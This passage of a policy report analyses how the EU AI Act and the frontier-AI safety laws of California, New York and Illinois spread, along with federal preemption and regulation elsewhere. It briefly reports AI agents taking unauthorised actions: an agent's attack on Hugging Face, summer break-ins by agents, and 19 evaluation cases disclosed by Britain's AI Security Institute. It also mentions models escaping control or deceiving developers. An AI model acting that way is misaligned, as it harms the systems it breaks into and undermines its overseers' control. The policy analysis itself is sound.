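The Act may also legally bind a company with headquarters outside the EU, so such a company isn't necessarily following it by choice. Hajdari's article opens by saying that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that it applies to any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. It can apply even if only the system's output is used in the EU, a rule that Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) calls difficult. A bank in Singapore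 that can't tell where its clients will use an AI-written report may decide to comply to be safe. The data don't show how many of the 96 companies the Act binds, so they are weak evidence of voluntary adoption.

The figures also mostly measure what companies say publicly. The researchers used a language model to search public documents for explicit statements, and people checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies may cite the Act without following it, or follow it without saying so. Across the whole sample, 40% of companies reported that a board or committee oversaw AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees the AI systems. Most of the companies use AI rather than build frontier models, so the figures are little evidence about the developers that matter most for the Act's model rules.

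### Products that Europeans get late or not at all

A company that dislikes a European rule can keep a product out of Europe without changing it for customers elsewhere. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, thought in January 2025 that such cases were becoming more common. Apple had decided not to offer its new AI services to consumers in the EU. Meta had delayed the launch there of Threads, its rival to Twitter, and offered only European users a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without targeted advertising.

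These examples show how easily companies can divide a digital service by market, but they are poor evidence about the AI Act. Meta delayed Threads because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and offered the paid version because of the GDPR. Italy's data-protection authority imposed the ban that led OpenAI to suspend its services there. Most of the AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect at the time.

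The FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* cites a survey that seems to show a larger problem. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches, a third had removed features to comply, and 60% reported delays in getting access to frontier models. But the AI Act is not British law, so it is impossible to tell from the combined figures how much of the delay the Act caused. Companies that struggle with a rule may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

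Delaying a European launch costs a company less than leaving the market, but it still loses revenue. A farmer who can't sell beef to Europe can sell it elsewhere, but an online service costs so little to supply to one more user that the company already serves everyone it can, so it can't replace the revenue from a European customer it turns away. The Centre for European Reform concludes that digital companies may be more exposed to European rules than exporters of goods. This applies less to frontier models, which need expensive computing power for every answer. When computing power is scarce, a developer can launch in America first and use its chips there, so a few months' delay in Europe may cost it very little.

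Customers' reactions also matter. A company risks its reputation by denying other customers a useful protection it gives Europeans, or by giving everyone a European feature they find irritating. A general promise of safety testing is therefore more likely to spread than another pop-up notice.

### What developers would have done anyway

Most of the leading American developers had promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before European law required it. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to let outside experts test models before release. Anthropic published a policy that September linking stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI published a similar one in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks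 for managing severe risks. Meta's refusal to sign the European code therefore doesn't show that it rejects testing in general.

If a developer already tests every model for its own reasons, the Act isn't the reason Americans use a tested model. European lawmakers were negotiating rules for these models during 2023, so some companies may have acted partly in anticipation of them. American state laws now require some of the same practices, so Europe's influence is even harder to isolate. The carmakers that signed agreements with California in 2019 also had mixed motives.

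The Act is more likely to have made a difference where developers were reluctant to act. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, developers had become more secretive about training data as competition increased. Large companies published summaries only around the time the Commission gained the power to punish them. The information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic also support this, because the AI Office asked for more than the companies had volunteered.

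The Act may matter most for safety testing if developers come to regret their voluntary commitments. A company can abandon such a commitment because a rival releases a stronger model or because a test takes too long. If it sells the same model in Europe, it now has to do the test at some point or risk losing that market. It can still reduce the burden by launching elsewhere first, which the Act doesn't prevent.

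## Frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down promptly (LegiPlex, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). The bill would also have required safety tests and yearly outside audits (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm.

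Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it targeted models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill.

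Newsom then asked a group of experts for another approach. Their June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which he signed exactly a year after the veto. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied them. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Within ten months, New York and Illinois had passed laws that share most of its text.

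### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text of the law, requires these companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

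Under California's law, a large developer that releases a model must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. On this point the law goes further than the EU's.

SB 53 lets each developer choose its own safety thresholds instead of setting a level of safety that a model must meet before release. The state can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one. For example, a developer that promised to hold back any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, then released one anyway, could face a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. It could instead rewrite the framework before the release to allow it, but it would have to publish the new version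 and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it harder to abandon the promise quietly.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over it, counts only if someone dies or gets hurt. If no one was hurt, an attack like the OpenAI agent's on Hugging Face would count only if it did catastrophic damage, or if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

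The law also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling their managers or the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must let them report anonymously. Their reports matter because SB 53 requires no outside inspection, so the state may have few other ways to learn that a company is ignoring its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving government the means to check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

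### New York moves towards California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some of their stricter terms, and Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it the next year. The table compares the original bill with the final version and California's law. The original bill's penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

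| | New York's original bill | New York's final law | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |
| Test for the largest developers | Cost of computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |

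The switch to a revenue test helps companies that have raised billions from investors but sold little so far. It may also exclude some Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues.

New York's final law is still stricter than California's in several ways. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while California's framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to register with a new state office, disclose their main owners and help pay for the office's work. But New York left out California's protections for whistleblowers.

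Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul might have weakened the bill even if California had done nothing, but she could offer the finished text of California's SB 53 instead. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, said some in the industry were treating the Californian law as the ceiling on AI safety. Other governments that copied California's exhaust limits usually had weaker limits or none, so copying raised their standards. New York was considering a bill stricter than SB 53, so moving closer to the Californian law weakened the bill.

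### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois generally took the stricter version of each clause in the California and New York laws, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains. Its law combines New York's 72-hour deadline and higher penalties with California's whistleblower protections. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside firm to check whether the developer has published the required documents and followed its framework. The act gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor, which was also a weakness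 of some factory audits. The developer must publish the audit report but may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information. DLA Piper notes that state officials have no explicit right to see the full version.

Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the Illinois law, said that an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly even though it had released a dangerous model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves.

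The table compares the three laws, based on their texts and on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk the same way.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, in more detail | Large developers, from 2028 |
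| Report with each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
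| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate. An OpenAI representative told senators that the company would prefer federal rules, but that the three states could together create "a de facto national direction of travel". The companies' support resembles the step in Vogel's sequence where firms that already meet a strict rule ask for it elsewhere. It also cost them little, going by Latham & Watkins's expectation that developers already prepared for California's and New York's laws would not have to spend significantly more for over a year.

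The audit was more contentious. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. According to the Daily Herald, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and duties in response to concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

### California returns to auditing

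Moses describes two laws on AI auditing that California passed in 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to audit AI companies, but no company has to use them. If someone sues a company over harm its AI caused, an audit is relevant to whether the company is liable but doesn't settle the question. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state register and meet standards of independence, but it doesn't require developers to have an audit.

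On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to put these laws into effect sooner. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on compulsory outside verification, auditors working inside AI companies, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that included compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement.

Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, which may have contributed to this change. But AI had also become much more capable since 2024, and the summer's break-ins by AI agents gave the governor a reason to act regardless of what other states did. His successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and will have to decide what to do with the recommendations.

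### Who follows the rules outside the three states

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. Lawyers have concluded that the laws work as a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers will offer their most advanced models in these states as well as everywhere else. DLA Piper adds that the public can read the required documents anywhere. Both arguments are plausible, but neither firm reports what any company has done.

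The laws also reach well beyond state borders. California requires a large developer's framework to cover its frontier models in general, not only those it sells to Californians. The state's duty to report incidents has no geographical limit, so read literally it covers an accident in Germany. New York's law applies to any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company that uses one framework for all its models is therefore probably obeying the law, so its behaviour is not evidence of a de facto California effect.

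As in Europe, developers had adopted some of these practices before any law required them. California's legislature declared in SB 53 that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them disclosed enough. Anthropic already had a similar policy when it published its framework for California's law in December 2025.

Better evidence would be a developer with revenue below $500 million that published a full framework anyway, or one that sent its incident reports to governments with no power to demand them. Incident reports may not spread the way public documents do, because they are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. People elsewhere may learn only what appears in anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due in 2027.

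Where the laws differ, a developer that operates in all three states has to meet the strictest rule on each point. If it must report an incident to New York within 72 hours, it gains little by waiting another 12 days to tell California. The Illinois audit could have a wider effect, because the auditor will examine a framework that the developer uses for all its models. People in California and Germany will be able to read the published report even though their own governments didn't require one.

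### Federal standards as a substitute

All three laws let developers meet some of their duties by following a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how this works.

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
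3. The state treats the developer as complying for as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks state law.

The third step can make voluntary federal guidance binding. A company can normally ignore such guidance, but once a state has designated it and the company has chosen to rely on it, the state can penalize the company for not meeting it.

In California and New York, a federal standard can substitute only for the state's incident-reporting rules. In Illinois it can substitute for the whole law, but only if it requires outside audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal rule with 72-hour reporting and Illinois-style audits could therefore replace the entire Illinois law and the reporting rules in the other two states. A weaker federal rule would not qualify, and developers would have to follow it in addition to the state laws.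 Federal officials who wanted to spare companies this duplication would have a reason to match the strictest state.

A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would similarly let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet some of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's article on the code of practice.

Morrison Foerster argues that these clauses also make the state laws easier to defend. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state laws even though Congress did not say so, for example because the two conflict. A state law that accepts equivalent federal rules is less likely to conflict with them. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly overrides the state laws.

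### The federal response

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as unconstitutional interference with trade between states. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. The wide reach of the three frontier laws makes the interstate trade argument easier to raise, but the task force still has to persuade a judge, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

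In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would stop states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office says that the three frontier laws would be "federalized".

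The draft borrows heavily from those laws. It requires safety frameworks from developers with revenue above $500 million and uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define a catastrophic risk. It would also raise the maximum penalty to $1 million a day, require audits by federally licensed organisations, and let state attorneys general enforce the rules. If it passed, it would extend the approach California began to all 50 states, much as Congress once did with the state's exhaust limits. But states could not add to the rules on development until the three years were over.

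In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The company had supported Illinois's audit law only months before, so a developer that supports a state law does not necessarily want states to keep their powers.

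### One federal rule or several state ones

Trahan's office argues that rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belong at the federal level, where officials can apply them better. OpenAI argues similarly, citing the federal government's resources, expertise and institutions. Their argument is persuasive for risks such as biological weapons, because assessing them well may require classified information that a state emergency agency doesn't have. A single rule would also spare developers from reporting the same incident to several states.

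The cost of complying with different state laws is so far a weaker argument in this field. The three laws share most of their wording, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The cost could rise if more states added their own requirements.

Opponents worry most that states would lose the power to pass stricter laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the House draft would turn the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but did not think it offered enough protection to justify overriding the states. Recent history supports their concern. If Congress had adopted SB 53 as a national rule in September 2025 and frozen state law for three years, New York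 could not have shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois could not have required audits, as both did within ten months.

The case for a federal minimum is therefore stronger than the case for stopping states from exceeding it. Congress could also compromise by allowing one stricter set of rules that other states may copy but not change, as it did with California's clean-air waiver.

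## Whether other governments follow on frontier AI

Dozens of governments copied European data-protection law, but few have followed Europe in regulating the companies that build AI models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed count so far. It covers the EU itself, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and thirteen others. None of the twenty is home to a company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

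### What twenty governments have adopted

In June and July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, often with a language model's help, and recorded when a full search found nothing. Outside experts reviewed the results.

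The researchers found 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22%, were legally binding. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, though EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

Most of the binding provisions do not apply to the companies that build models. Britain's twelve, for example, are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers. Only the EU and South Korea have binding rules in force that require developers in every sector to assess their models' risks. Schwab and colleagues include in their detailed findings a Korean provision that requires developers to evaluate their models, although they write in their summary that no government outside the EU does this. Outside the EU, none of the twenty has a binding rule requiring developers to report serious incidents.

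Governments outside the EU have mainly taken a list of topics and the idea of high-risk uses from Europe. None has adopted the AI Act's category of general-purpose models by name. It makes sense for them to regulate the organizations that use AI first, because a government can easily inspect a local bank or hospital, while the developer may have no staff in the country.

The comparison favours the EU somewhat, because the researchers based their four areas partly on the AI Act. They also studied only texts, so they can't say whether similar wording was copied from Europe or came from a shared source such as the OECD.

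Switzerland has only one document with relevant provisions, which an expert reviewer attributed to the country's reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. If European law already shapes the AI products that Swiss customers buy, the Swiss government has less reason to pass its own law. A strict market can therefore make other governments less likely to copy its rules.

### South Korea, Japan and Brazil

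South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes it as following the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law. The Korean act requires transparency about generative AI and sets further duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields. Operators of those systems must have a plan for protecting users, let people intervene, and document their safety measures, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026).

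The act's safety rules for "high-performance" models are closer to the American ones. They apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, and Korean officials took the American use of that figure into account. A model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the Korean safety rules, even though the EU would presume that it poses a systemic risk.

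South Korean officials called these safety duties a world first, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026), although the EU's own safety duties had applied since August 2025. The Korean government believed at the time that no existing model met its criteria, according to Slashdot's news summary, *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Schwab and colleagues at the law firm Baker Botts explain that a draft notice would require developers to report serious incidents within seven days, but it was still out for consultation when they wrote.

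The government also suspended fines for the first year. According to the Korean report *Employers: Extend the AI Basic Act's Grace Period* (Kim, 2026), that period ends in January 2027, and the main employers' federation has asked for an extension because officials have not settled the detailed criteria. European influence may still grow. In the Korean report *EU AI Act Enforcement Gets Under Way* (Lee and Nam, 2026), the law professor Choi Kyoung-jin said Seoul might consult the EU's criteria when it revises its rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI, though those rules cover uses of AI rather than frontier models.

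Japan has no binding law aimed at general-purpose models. Its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to test their models before release and again after any major update. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so counting laws probably understates the pressure on them.

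Brazil copied the GDPR closely, but its AI bill, introduced in 2023, has not yet passed. The bill would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents. Brazil's binding rules on AI so far concern courts, elections and crime. Its courts must report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, but the companies that built the models do not have to. Brazil also has less to gain from copying the AI Act than it had from copying the GDPR, because the AI Act offers no equivalent of an adequacy decision.

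A bill that stays close to the European text can also meet resistance at home. One expert said the Chilean government's version was closely modelled on the AI Act and that universities, companies and civil-society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Meanwhile, Chile's consumer agency only recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

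### Technical standards

Schwab and colleagues found 21 provisions in these laws and guidelines that call for safety testing, and the great majority set no threshold for passing. Technical standards could set those thresholds, and whoever writes them could influence many countries at once. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, points out that national standards often follow international ones, so the EU could spread its policies by getting them into the international standards.

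World trade rules encourage this. WTO members must base their technical rules for products on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, and they must notify other members when they depart from them. *Soft Power, Hard Standards* (Lucian Cernat and Hannah Preuss, 2026) uses such notifications to compare European and Chinese influence in Africa. *International Regulatory Geopolitics* (Claussen, 2026) reports the results of that comparison for two industries.

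| Standards behind African governments' rules | Telecoms equipment | Construction materials |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on international standards | More than half | Not reported by Claussen |
| African standards | 34% | 42% |
| European standards | Less than 16% | 26% |

The telecoms figure for Europe is an upper limit. It is based on the assumption that each notification counts once, and it includes Chinese and all other foreign standards.

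Cernat and Preuss conclude that Europe has more influence than China in these industries, but African governments wrote their own standards more often than they used European ones. The figures also leave out any European influence on the international standards, which could matter more. Claussen raises this possibility for the United States, whose experts may work through the international bodies instead of promoting purely American standards.

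Europe has little to export by this route in AI yet, because its standards bodies have not finished a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Meanwhile, Mok writes in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that China wants the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, to lead on AI standards.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

Europe's leverage over a developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving its market, and most Chinese developers would lose little. According to figures in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), Chinese chatbots have 0.03% of the European chatbot market and American ones have more than 95%. Among German companies that use AI, 2% rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Qwen, both Chinese, while more than 76% rely on American models.

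Chinese rules also have different aims. Mok describes a party-state that seeks central control, supports favoured industries and uses surveillance to preserve its rule. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and complying with European law does not help a developer meet that requirement. The Chinese market is also large enough for a developer to grow without European customers.

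Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users may also get these models through a hosting company that has no contract with the developer. The EU can order a developer to stop offering a model in Europe, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If the developer earns nothing in Europe, the threat of exclusion from that market gives it little reason to comply.

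Some large American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on the trend, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the models appeal to companies because of their low cost, good performance and ease of customisation. These examples don't show how common the practice is, but they show that a Chinese developer can gain important users in the West without selling to them.

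Governments can still regulate the companies that host or use open-weight models. The two chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would protect those users, but the developer would have a reason to change the model only if it wanted their business.

### What market access cannot reach

A government that controls only entry to its market has little power over an AI model until someone offers the model there. The table lists the main gaps and the governments best placed to fill them.

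| Gap | Why market access doesn't help | Who could regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Models that a company uses internally before release | The company hasn't put them on the market | The government of the place where the company develops them |
| Military and national-security use | Lawmakers usually exempt it | The state that uses the AI, or several states by treaty |
| Developers that give up the market | They have no sales there to lose | Their home government |
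| Open-weight models that people have already downloaded | Nobody can recall the copies | Governments where companies host or use them |

A model can do harm while its developer uses it internally, before anyone sells it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action. California can demand reports on the risks of internal use because several large developers work there.

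The exemptions for defence are broad. The AI Act excludes systems only for military, defence or national-security purposes, and South Korea exempts AI used solely for defence or national security, leaving the details to a presidential decree. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey because governments keep many of the rules secret.

If companies are counted by where they are headquartered, only the United States and China could regulate frontier models where companies create them. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but estimates put both companies' models below the 10²⁶ threshold. Counting by headquarters may understate Britain's position, because Google DeepMind does much of its research in London and Britain could set rules for that work even though Google is American.

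Rules on development are vulnerable to the Delaware effect, because a company can move a training run or a research team to a country with looser rules. But moving a laboratory is much harder than changing a company's registration.

### American objections

American critics argue that the AI Act mainly burdens American companies. Nagrath, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, notes that seven of the twelve developers whose models have probably crossed the EU's compute threshold are American, and only one is European. She fears that the cost of compliance and the threat of fines will discourage American investment, while Chinese companies with few European customers use their money to catch up.

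Nagrath also objects that the fines depend on a company's worldwide revenue, which may come mostly from other products. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and expected about $13 billion a year from AI. The Act's highest fine, 7% of worldwide revenue, would be $19.7 billion. But the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is still large but less than the AI revenue. A company that complies pays no fine, so the effect on competition with China depends mostly on compliance costs, which are probably small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

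The US government has made European digital rules a trade issue, and President Trump's threats after the Google fine show that enforcement could be expensive for Europe. American companies have also objected to rules elsewhere. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked South Korea to address "serious concerns" about its draft rules, including those on transparency and high-impact systems (CCIA 2025). A smaller country that copies the EU may face the same American pressure and have a much smaller market to bargain with.

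Mok reports that some people in European government and industry, especially in France and Germany, consider the AI Act too burdensome for start-ups and smaller companies. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which other governments may consider when deciding whether to copy it.

### Rules written for richer countries

A law that suits Europe may not suit a poorer country. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) summarises critics' concerns that such countries have different social norms and economies, and less capacity to enforce complicated rules. These countries also had little say in writing the rules. No African country took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject.

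The African Union's 2024 AI strategy covers bias and data protection, as EU law does, but it also emphasises electronic waste, the water that data centres use, unemployment and the erosion of local knowledge. An African country that copied the AI Act might devote its few regulators to European priorities and neglect these other concerns.

Evidence from data protection gives this concern some support. Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel (2025), in *The Brussels effect in Africa*, compared African countries' rules on sending data abroad. The European model did not appear to increase trade in digital services within Africa. But trade is only one way to judge a privacy law, and the result may not apply to AI.

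ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) goes further, calling the spread of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" driven by economic pressure. That claim is hard to reconcile with what has happened in AI. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the twenty-jurisdiction survey, while richer countries such as Japan have preferred guidance. But Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have not yet passed their bills. If Europe were forcing its AI rules on poorer countries, more of those rules would probably be law there by now.

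Others worry that the AI Act protects too little. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that it treats AI like a product whose risk is the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. This approach works for a faulty machine but can miss damage to people's rights, such as when many small intrusions add up. Governments that copy the Act would also copy this weakness.

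### Support for an international minimum

Tanker owners backed a common rule once the United States had acted, but companies bound by a strict rule can also ask for it to be relaxed. *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect*, by the think tank cep, reports a survey, not about AI, in which over two-thirds of companies had to apply EU product standards in at least some of their sales outside Europe. About 70% thought this hurt their sales. Such a company may find it easier to lobby Brussels for a weaker rule than dozens of other governments for a stricter one.

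AI companies have mostly asked for uniform rules, which need not be strict. OpenAI wants a single American standard but supported Illinois's law in the meantime. In October 2026 Amazon Web Services described South Korea's first year under its AI Basic Act, which emphasised guidance over penalties, as an example for other countries. It also favoured basing national rules on international standards because differences between countries discourage investment, according to the Korean report *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act Is a Reference Case for Global Regulation* (Sim, 2026).

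China and the United States, the two governments that matter most for frontier models, have taken different positions. In July 2025 China published a 13-point plan for global AI governance that called for cooperation through the United Nations. Mok thinks the plan is also meant to secure China a leading role. The American plan, released three days earlier, focused on exporting American AI to allies. In it, the US government accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and being open to Chinese influence.

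Campaigners have called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things that AI must never do or be able to do. Schwab and colleagues found little national law on which to base such an agreement. Of the 127 prohibitions in their survey, only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive hacking abilities. No prohibition specified how capable a model must be before the ban applies. The European code of practice and the safety frameworks that American states require would be more useful to negotiators, although both leave developers to set many of the limits.
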